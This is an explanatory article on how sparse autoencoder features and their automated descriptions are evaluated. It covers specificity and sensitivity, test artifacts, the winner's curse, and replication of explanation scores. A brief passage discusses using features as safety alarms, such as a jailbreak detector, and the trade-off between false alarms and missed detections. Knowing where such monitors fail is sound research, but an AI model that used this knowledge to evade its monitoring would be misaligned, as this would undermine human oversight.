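How much the weak activations matter also depends on how the feature is used. One use is steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the model runs to change its behavior. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Setting the transit feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have.

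In both cases, the feature was inactive in the original text, so its usual weak activations on other subjects were irrelevant, and the top examples were a good guide to what steering would do. But the experiments set the feature to five or ten times its maximum, so they are weak evidence about its effect at ordinary levels.

Suppressing a feature, by contrast, also removes its weak activations. When researchers suppressed a supposed coffee feature, as described earlier, the model stopped using the word "coffin". Anyone who wants to remove a feature safely needs to know everything it responds to and how much each response affects the output.

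Weak activations matter most to someone who uses a feature as an alarm, because they can cause false alarms even if they have no effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues list such alarms as one possible use of their method.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which describes a system that detects attempts to get around a model's safeguards, tries several thresholds for each feature. These include the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the feature's observed activations, their mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the highest activation observed.

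But higher thresholds also miss more of what the alarm is meant to catch. For the two-concept feature, used as an alarm for A and with percentiles taken over its active inputs, the results would be:

| Alarm threshold | Alarms per 10,000 active inputs | Alarms that are really A | A inputs that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 10,000 | 5% | 100% |
| 90th percentile (2.5) | 1,000 | 22% | 43% |
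| 99th percentile (5.8) | 100 | 72% | 14% |
| 7.7 | 42 | 90% | 8% |

No threshold makes the feature both an accurate and a sensitive alarm for A. A threshold high enough for 90% of the alarms to be correct would miss 92% of the A inputs. The feature would still look like an excellent alarm from its top 20 examples, because about 97% of them would be A.

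## Why can a wrong explanation still score well?

If someone describes the two-concept feature as "A" and tests that description on examples the explainer never saw, the test will probably confirm the mistake if those examples were also chosen by strength. When 10,000 inputs activate the feature, the ten strongest are all A about 93% of the time, even though 95% of the 10,000 are B. In those cases, a researcher could use five of the ten to write the description and the other five to test it, and "A" would fit all ten.

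Many tests also include some randomly chosen text, but this helps little when the feature is rare. A few random excerpts will usually contain no tokens that activate the feature, so leaving B out of the description doesn't lower its score.

### Too narrow or too broad

A description can be too narrow, leaving out inputs that activate the feature, or too broad, covering inputs that don't. Let S be the set of inputs on which the feature is active and C the set of inputs that fit the description. Then

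specificity = |S ∩ C| / |S|

sensitivity = |S ∩ C| / |C|

where |S ∩ C| is the number of inputs in both sets. A description that is too narrow gives low specificity, and one that is too broad gives low sensitivity.

Papers on explanation scores usually call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision". Anyone who uses the feature to detect the concept, as in the alarm example, would swap the two words. Medical statisticians use "specificity" to mean the share of inputs lacking the concept for which the feature is inactive. The safest way to tell which quantity a paper reports is to check the denominator.

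*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the two errors with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary feature is active on the three pets. The last column below gives intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures in both S and C divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Description | Specificity | Sensitivity | IoU |
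|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the usual test, people look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. Because the test uses only active pictures, it measures only specificity. "Animal" and "picture" would therefore get the same perfect score as "pet".

Testing only pictures that fit the description has the opposite problem. If a feature responds to pets, "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". According to Oikarinen and colleagues, tests that generate new inputs from a description tend to favour narrow descriptions in this way.

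### Which scores fall when a description gets worse?

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any scoring formula should pass. Both tests start with correct labels, which are 1 for inputs that contain the concept and 0 for the rest. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes random 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a description that is too broad.

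The score should fall in both tests. The researchers put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, ignored drops of 0.001 or less, and required a drop in more than 90% of cases. They used real neurons from image and language models, as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

Only five of the 18 metrics passed:

- IoU
- F1, the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, which is 2|S ∩ C| / (|S| + |C|)
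- correlation between the activations and the labels
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between the two errors across all thresholds

Plain accuracy failed because most inputs neither activate the feature nor contain the concept. Suppose a feature perfectly matches a concept found in one input in 10,000. Doubling the number of inputs labeled as containing the concept adds one wrong prediction per 10,000 inputs, so accuracy falls from 100% to 99.99%, even though half the labeled inputs don't activate the feature. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is.

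Correlation passed only when the inputs were a uniform random sample, in which case extra labels lowered it for 99.9% of the real neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues then imitated the "top-and-random" samples that OpenAI had used, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random. With these samples, extra labels lowered the correlation only 60% of the time, because the sample often left out the inputs on which the broad description was wrong. If the extra labels are on 1% of inputs, 25 random inputs include none of those inputs 78% of the time.

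The researchers repeated the test with real broader categories instead of random labels and got nearly identical results. Broader categories are a more realistic test, because a description that is too broad usually goes wrong on related inputs, such as cats when a dog feature is labelled "animal".

They also tested the metrics on neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, such as the outputs of an image classifier. They measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0. Correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling but 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, so adding random inputs to the strongest ones gave no improvement over specificity alone, which scored 0.67.

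### The "don't stop" neuron

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" still got a high score. The strongest excerpts all fit that description, and random excerpts would expose the error only if one happened to contain "stop" in another phrase. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao, a member of their team at OpenAI, with discovering the neuron during their original project and first noticing that the automatic descriptions were too broad.

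Jing Huang and colleagues calculated how unlikely this is in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their example is a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The test uses five of the neuron's strongest excerpts and five random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

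1 − (1 − p)⁵,

or about 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the wrong description gets exactly the same score as the right one 99.5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues say this problem gets worse as SAEs get larger and their features become rarer and more specific. It still affects recent work. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned some of the features' descriptions into text-matching patterns. About half of these descriptions were almost perfect, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. This kind of check works only for descriptions that a text pattern can express, so it reveals little about more abstract features.

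### How good were OpenAI's best descriptions?

Huang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's descriptions. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and write a sentence around each one. To measure specificity, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fitted the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the incorrect or ambiguous ones.

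The average sensitivity was 0.64, the average specificity was 0.50 and the average F1 was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real descriptions contained useful information. But neurons often failed to activate on text that matched their descriptions, and often activated on text that didn't. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

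Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so a higher score didn't indicate a better description. But all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so a description scoring 0.9 could still be better than one scoring 0.2.

Counting every activation above zero is also a strict standard for a neuron. A higher threshold might well have improved specificity, since descriptions tend to fit stronger activations better.

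The researchers then tested whether the descriptions could identify neurons that the model used. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they selected neurons by the scores of the matching descriptions, replaced their activations with those from a different input, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Selecting neurons by how well their activations tracked the concept worked much better. This is a serious problem for anyone using the descriptions to decide which part of a model to edit.

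### Why not test on ordinary text?

Uniform sampling would fix the problem with correlation, but it takes a lot of computation for rare features. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI's team added top-and-random scores partly because neurons are rarely active. For a feature active on one token in 3,500, a random sample needs about 70,000 tokens to contain 20 active ones, and a language model would have to make a prediction for each token in the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this computation by running their label tests on data with existing labels.

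Bricken and colleagues used an enriched sample, meaning one that contains far more active inputs than ordinary text does. For each feature, Claude 2 read the description and predicted activations in 60 examples:

- six from the highest activation band
- two from each of the 12 other bands
- ten random examples
- twenty in which the feature's strongest tokens appeared in other contexts

The last group tests for errors like the "don't stop" one. If a feature is active on "the" only in text about machine learning, for instance, these examples would contain "the" in other text, and a description that covered every "the" would make many wrong predictions.

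The researchers also tried reweighting the sample to match ordinary text using importance sampling, which a later section covers. They gave random examples a weight of 1. They weighted examples from each band by the share of all tokens that activate the feature, multiplied by the share of the feature's activations that fall in that band.

This weighting is correct in principle but worked badly. Most of the features Bricken and colleagues studied were active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. For a feature active on one token in 10,000, the active examples have a combined weight of roughly 0.0002, compared with 10 for the random ones. An explanation that predicts zero almost everywhere therefore does well, while even a few false positives lower the score sharply. They found that many features scored close to zero under this weighting, and that it favoured descriptions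 that were too restrictive.

Enriched samples therefore seem reasonable, as long as they can expose both kinds of error. Active examples from the whole activation range can show that a description is too narrow. Showing that it is too broad requires hard negatives, which are inactive inputs that resemble active ones. EleutherAI points out that randomly chosen counterexamples are only a weak test of whether a description is too broad.

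*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both types of example. Its tests include up to 50 active examples from the four quartiles of a feature's activations, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder inactive ones on which a similar feature is active. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simpler test, with ten inactive examples and ten active ones sampled in proportion to activation strength. That would expose "A" as a wrong description of the two-concept feature, because only about 14% of the active examples would be A. But the test doesn't specifically include near misses like "stop" without "don't".

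Reporting the two errors separately also helps. Liu and colleagues test each description on text that fits it and on similar text that doesn't, then combine the two results into a harmonic mean. However, a description passes only if both results are at least 0.8, so one with results of 1 and 0.67 would fail despite a mean of 0.80.

Gao and colleagues described features with short token patterns that can include wildcards. A program can match these patterns against a lot of text without a language model, so measuring sensitivity takes much less compute. They built the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen active examples, rather than the strongest ones, and used another 16 to measure specificity. For one feature, sensitivity was 0.97 but specificity was 0.56, so the feature was nearly always active when the patterns matched, but the patterns missed almost half of the active examples. Such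 patterns also can't express most abstract concepts.

### One description for many features

A description can also be too general to distinguish a feature from similar ones. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that researchers had written for 722 SAE features in two models. The researchers labeled 101 of them "plural nouns", and 82% of all the features shared a label with at least one other. In some of their notes, the researchers added that a "plural nouns" feature is active only in algebra or scientific contexts, which the label omits.

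Most tests would miss that an explanation such as "plural nouns" is too broad, because they compare a feature's active examples with unrelated text. McCann proposes asking the judge to distinguish text that activates the feature from text that activates only a similar feature. If the explanation fits both, the judge can only guess.

A shared label can still be correct. The 101 features come from 18 layers, and features in two of those layers could both respond to all plural nouns. McCann also suggests dividing a description's score by the number of features that share it, but this would unfairly penalise correct shared descriptions.

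### Scoring well without reading the description

A wrong explanation can also score well if the test examples reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for this problem in "fuzzing" tests, in which a language model sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small, active examples averaged 1.9 marked tokens and inactive examples averaged 3.6.

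A rule that ignores the description and counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples. The rule needed the number of marks in the inactive examples as an input. A version without this information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

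OpenAI's top-and-random tests have a different weakness, which is that predictions can score well without using the neuron's description. Each neuron's file lists its five strongest excerpts first. Across 400 neurons, predicting an activation of 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions.

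GPT-4 couldn't have used the order of the excerpts, because it didn't have access to it. But the comparison shows how much of the score can come from separating strongly activating excerpts from random ones, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. A vague description of what the strongly activating excerpts are about could be enough to get much of that score.

Chen found no good evidence that such clues had made published rankings of features or SAEs wrong. When Chen removed the clues from the fuzzing tests, the accuracy of one of the original judging models hardly changed, so that model had apparently not relied on them. The results mainly give reason to distrust the level of a score, which van der Ben and colleagues found also depends on the test's settings. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the best score achievable without the description. Shuffling the descriptions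 among features is another useful check, because a score that measures the description should then fall sharply.

### High scores with low sensitivity

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without a written description. For each feature, they collected its ten strongest examples and five others sampled by activation strength. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like these and counted how many activated the feature.

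If the researchers had generated the texts from a description, a low result could have meant that the description was wrong rather than that the feature was unreliable. In early experiments, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Based on the samples, they thought this happened because some descriptions were too general.

They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9. But 82 of those, or 6%, were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

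Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because there were only ten texts per feature. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would score 0.2 or less under one time in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the 23.

The new texts don't seem to have been the problem either. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave 83% of the real examples the same rating.

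Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra, because training rewards the SAE for using fewer features at once. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more features had lower average sensitivity, as we would expect if absorption were a common cause.

The 6% figure may not apply to features in general. Before testing, the researchers removed features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, these made up 79% of the original sample.

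The method also starts mainly from top examples, so it measures how reliably a feature responds to the concept in its strongest inputs. The two-concept feature could get a perfect score because new texts about A would activate it, even though most of the inputs that activate it are about B. Sensitivity is a useful addition to specificity but can't replace it.

### Similar scores for random networks

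In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models had learned nothing from text, except in one version that kept the learned token embeddings (the list of numbers that represents each token). Fuzzing scores were often similar for random and trained models, especially among the larger ones.

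The scores still had some meaning. In a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, and the scores fell almost to chance. Even a random network preserves some information about its input, because the same token is converted to the same starting numbers each time.

The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had seen this in their one-layer model, where the features of a randomised version had a higher median automated score than the real ones. Many of the randomised features were active on the same single token even in the weakest activation bands, which made them very easy to describe. Human raters preferred the real features, partly because they also considered the features' effects on the model's output.

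Many of these high-scoring descriptions may therefore be correct. If a feature is active only on the word "because", its top examples are typical of all its activations, and a simple description covers them all. But a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a similar result for SAEs with random values in place of some that they would normally learn. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Comparing SAEs by their average scores can therefore favour one with many simple features over one with more interesting features that are harder to describe.

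### Testing features without a written description

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose testing directly whether a person or a language model can recognise what activates a feature. In their main method, intruder detection, the judge sees four examples that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. All four active examples come from the same tenth of the feature's activations, so the researchers can compare strong and weak activations without choosing a description for either.

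The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They were less accurate on weak activations but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features their accuracy on weak activations stayed above 75%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model could probably do most of this work.

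They also tested a faster method that uses a small model to turn each example into a list of numbers and measures whether a feature's active examples have similar lists. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores.

Removing the description prevents a bad one from distorting the result, but some of the problems described above remain. The intruder activates other features and is often about something else, so the "don't stop" neuron would probably pass whether or not the judge realised that "don't" mattered. Single-token features from a random network would probably pass too. Because each question uses only one tenth of the range, a feature that responded to one concept when strongly active and another when weakly active could get a perfect score.

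Paulo and Belrose tested for this last possibility by using five active examples, one of them from a different tenth than the other four. If a feature responded to the same thing at every strength, the judge should do no better than guessing which example was different. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, so many features must respond to something noticeably different when they are weakly active. It found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because weak examples often have little in common, so a strong one doesn't stand out.

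## Why do the best-scoring features do worse on a second test?

Researchers select features as well as examples. Someone who scores 1,000 features may put the ten best in a paper, pick one of them for steering, or study only those above a cutoff. A feature's activation on a given text is fixed, but its score can vary widely between tests because it depends on which examples the test used, how the explainer worded the description and how the judge answered. Top-ranked features usually score well partly because they are good and partly because they were lucky. They are unlikely to be as lucky in a second test, so their scores tend to fall, an effect known as the winner's curse.

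### Luck at the top of a ranking

We can write a feature's score as s = q + e, where q is the average score it would get over many repeats of the test and e is the error in this one. Suppose 1,000 features all have a q of 0.70, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best feature will score about 0.86, and the top ten will average about 0.83. On a second test, those ten will average about 0.70.

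The errors average zero across all 1,000 features, so the test itself is unbiased. The bias comes from picking the features with the largest positive errors. This bias grows with the number of features, because more features mean more chances of an extreme error. The best of 100 would score about 0.83, and the best of 100,000 about 0.92. If the features really differ in quality, the top ten will be better than average, but their scores will still overstate how much better.

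Statisticians have mostly studied this problem with a cutoff instead of a ranking. Let β be the true size of an effect, b an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of it, and se the standard error of b. By the usual 5% standard, the result is statistically significant if |b| is more than 1.96 times se. The study's power is the chance of that happening. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, analysed the exaggeration ratio,

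E(|b|, given that the result is significant) / |β|.

They proved that this ratio is always above 1 and depends only on |β|/se and the cutoff. It falls as |β|/se rises. Power rises with |β|/se, so the exaggeration is worst when power is low. Earlier researchers had seen this in simulations but hadn't proved it. Van Zwet and Cator's formulas give these values for the 5% cutoff:

| Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | 95% intervals that contain the true effect |
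|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times | 97% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 95% |
| 20% | 2.3 times | 87% |
| 10% | 3.7 times | 71% |

At 10% power, the true effect is far below the cutoff, so an estimate can pass only with a large error, usually in the direction of the effect.

The last column concerns the ordinary confidence interval, b ± 1.96 se, which contains the true effect 95% of the time across all studies. Van Zwet and Cator proved that among significant results, it contains the true effect less than 95% of the time whenever |β|/se is below 1.96, which corresponds to a power of about 50%. Just above that point, the interval contains the true effect slightly more than 95% of the time. A correctly calculated interval can therefore be too optimistic when it is reported for a selected result.

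A stricter cutoff makes the exaggeration worse for any given effect. Van Zwet and Cator warn that lowering the 5% standard, which some statisticians have proposed to make research more reliable, could backfire for this reason. Similarly, someone who reports only features scoring above 0.9 instead of 0.8 will probably get better features, but ones whose scores are more inflated by luck.

### How much do scientific results shrink?

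Researchers in other fields have measured the drop by repeating published studies. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. The researchers converted the results to correlations where they could, to compare effect sizes. The average was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. Of the 97 original results that were positive, only 35 were significant in the same direction the second time.

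The replications had 92% power on average to detect effects of the original size. If the original estimates had all been accurate, about 89 of the 97 replications should have succeeded. But a study with 92% power to detect one effect has only about 39% power to detect an effect half as large. So a researcher who uses a selected result to choose the sample size for a second test will tend to choose one that is too small.

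Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this on a larger scale, testing 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. About 49% of the papers replicated, after weighting for papers with several claims. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and of researchers to leave the others unpublished, probably accounts for a good part of the drop, but the winner's curse doesn't require it. Tyner and colleagues chose only positive claims to replicate, so they would have expected some decline even if journals had published everything. Their choice can't have been the main source of selection, though, because about 90% of all the claims in a sample of 200 papers were already significant. Most of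 the selection had probably happened before publication.

Both projects also discuss causes other than selection. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original in its participants, setting or quality. Tyner and colleagues add that researchers sometimes inflate the original result by trying several analyses. The drop therefore doesn't measure the winner's curse alone.

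Selection can inflate feature scores even without publication bias. If a website published the score of every feature in an SAE, a visitor who sorted the list and took the top ten would still tend to get overestimates.

### Repeating the tests on features

Van der Ben and colleagues did something close to a replication project for explanation scores in July 2026. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. They chose features at random and used about 160 to 270 in most comparisons. They gave each feature four scores:

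- simulation, the correlation between predicted and real activations
- detection, how well a judge separates the feature's strongest sequences from inactive ones, where 0.5 is chance
- fuzzing, the marked-token test described earlier, where 0.5 is again chance
- purity, how consistently sequences that fit the description activate the feature more strongly than those that don't

They then varied one part of the procedure at a time. They used four corpora (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code), two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini), and four wordings of each description (the original and three paraphrases). They also drew five random sets of ten examples from each feature's 100 strongest sequences. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

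Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the procedure changes. The correlation is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and 0 if the differences between features are no more stable than chance. Estimates can be slightly negative. Van der Ben and colleagues generally treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good. Each cell below lists the result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

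| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Example draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to most scores, which is reassuring, although the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases. Only the fuzzing score changed a lot, so van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

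The results for new draws are much worse than those for new corpora, and harder to excuse. A feature may score differently on different corpora because it is really specialised, but the researcher's choice of ten sequences from among its strongest is arbitrary and shouldn't change its rank.

For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another at rates near or below chance. The published overlap figures convert to about 0.3 to 1.3 shared features on average between two lists of ten, compared with about 0.4 to 0.6 for random lists. Fuzzing did somewhat better, with two or three shared features. By contrast, rewording the descriptions left about nine of the top ten detection features in place.

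Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the sequences used in the test. New examples producing new descriptions is not the main problem. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Three of the five descriptions are identical as printed, but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The feature's detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that measuring the similarity of two descriptions is no substitute for repeating the test.

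Part of the instability may come from how the draws were set up. The average simulation score for all Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. With 239 features, chance should change the average by only around 0.02. The same two draws also gave the lowest and highest averages for Apertus, with similar values. Something common to all the features in a draw, such as a shared random seed, probably contributed to the differences.

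Such shifts lower the intraclass correlation even if the features keep their order. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the values for simulation and purity to between 0.01 and 0.12. They would still be very low, and a shift common to every feature can't explain why the top tens changed.

### Twenty judgements per feature

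The detection test used at most ten active and ten inactive sequences per feature. If a judge had a 67% chance of being right on each of 20 independent sequences, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.1. The actual scores on the Pile had a standard deviation of 0.09. Most of the differences between features could therefore be noise, although the judgements were probably not all independent or equally difficult.

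With so few sequences, detection scores also move in steps of 0.05, so many features tie. When many are tied near the top, the choice of ten among them is partly arbitrary. This may explain why two explainers' top tens on Pythia shared only about one feature, even though their detection scores had a good intraclass correlation of 0.75.

A low intraclass correlation can mean that the test is inaccurate or that the features have similar quality. If their quality is similar, even a fairly accurate test would rank them inconsistently. In both cases, someone choosing features would learn little from the highest score about which feature is best.

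Averages are much more stable than individual scores. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora, because features that scored too high by luck largely cancelled out those that scored too low. So a paper's average score can be fairly reliable even when its list of best features is not.

Even averages are a weak basis for choosing between types of SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types and estimated that the choice accounted for at most 15% of the variance in any score, and usually 3% or less. They attributed the rest to corpus, draw, explainer and wording. They describe these percentages as approximate and tested only one layer of each model with one judge. Tests with hundreds of examples per feature should be more stable than theirs.

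### What happens to a score of 0.90?

Suppose a Pythia feature gets a detection score of 0.90 on one corpus. The average across features is about 0.67, and the intraclass correlation across corpora is 0.15. The best guess for the feature's score on a new corpus is

0.67 + 0.15 × (0.90 − 0.67) ≈ 0.70.

The feature scored 0.23 above average on the first test, and we should expect it to score only 0.03 above average on the second. The published 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.21, which puts the expected score between about 0.69 and 0.72.

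This calculation assumes that scores have the same average and spread on both corpora, and that the expected second score rises linearly with the first, even near the top. It also assumes that we know nothing else about the feature except that it was one of those tested. The spreads are only roughly equal, since the standard deviation was 0.09 on the Pile and 0.14 on code. The 0.70 is an average over many such features, so any one of them could easily score 0.60 or 0.80.

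Part of the expected drop may come from a real difference between the corpora rather than from luck. If the feature is easier to describe on the first corpus, 0.90 could be about right there and 0.70 about right elsewhere. Separating luck from a real difference would require repeated tests on each corpus, and the correction methods in the next section can use those results.

### Features that seem to represent reasoning

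Some selected features fail a second test for reasons that have little to do with noise. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of finding features that supposedly represent reasoning. The method picks the features whose activations differ most between text in which a model reasons step by step and ordinary text.

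Ma and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They took the 100 features with the highest d in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In their main experiments, the average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. With about 1,000 texts of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a d above 0.2, even for the best of 16,384 features. So the differences were real, and repeating the comparison with new texts from the same sources would probably select many of the same features.

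But reasoning text also contains many stock words, such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". The researchers found the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, became noticeably more active. Adding "wait" to a plain sentence adds no reasoning, so these features seem to respond at least partly to vocabulary.

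The upper figure may itself be somewhat inflated by a winner's curse, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by whichever had the strongest effect. A d of 0.2 was enough to count. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of features reached a d of 0.8, which is much harder to attribute to picking the best of several attempts.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that inserted tokens had not activated. They used Gemini 3 Pro to hypothesize what each feature responded to and to try to write two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on a set of reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of strongly activating reasoning that kept the meaning but lowered the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to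 produce three of each. The researchers judged that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature.

Rewriting a top example should lower its activation somewhat even if the concept stays. But the expected fall in the earlier example of signal and interference was only 20%, and these paraphrases had to bring the activation about 95% below its highest level. The test's bigger weakness is that someone who searches hard enough can find exceptions to almost any description. The counterexamples show that these features don't track reasoning perfectly, but they don't show how often the features fail to do so on ordinary text. Running the same search on a well-understood feature, such as the one for Arabic script, would help show how strict the test is.

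Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs may favour stock words. In their simplified model, each piece of reasoning combines one fixed cue with variation spread over many other directions. The SAE's penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the variation has a total strength of 1 spread over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.3. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7. The other coefficients are typically around 0.1, because their squares add up to 1, so nearly all of them become zero. Reasoning could still be present in the model, spread over many features or stored in a form that no single feature captures.

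### Important in only one training run

Researchers also rank features by ablation damage, which is how much worse the model predicts text when they set the feature to zero. Unlike an explanation score, this measure requires no description or judge. Even so, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the top-ranked features are often missing from a second SAE trained on the same model and data.

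The researchers trained SAEs on ten models, varying the random seed that sets each SAE's starting values. They counted a feature as shared if an SAE trained with a different seed had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Four other models gave similar results.

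In GPT-2, the pattern held when the researchers resampled the articles used to measure the damage, so the damage was not due to a chance choice of articles. Anyone who tested the same SAE on new text would probably confirm that these features mattered. They would have to train another SAE to see the problem.

It arises from massive activations, a few enormous values that language models produce at certain tokens. In the middle layers of these models, they put between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance along a single direction, v. An SAE can represent v with one feature, but it can also combine two features that point along v + u and v − u, where u is some other direction:

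v = ½(v + u) + ½(v − u).

The two u terms cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. Another training run can use a different u and reconstruct equally well with different features. Setting one of the pair to zero removes half of v and leaves an unwanted −½u. In four models, the researchers removed only the part of each top feature outside v. This alone caused 88% to 100% of the original damage, which supports the idea that the damage comes from breaking the cancellation.

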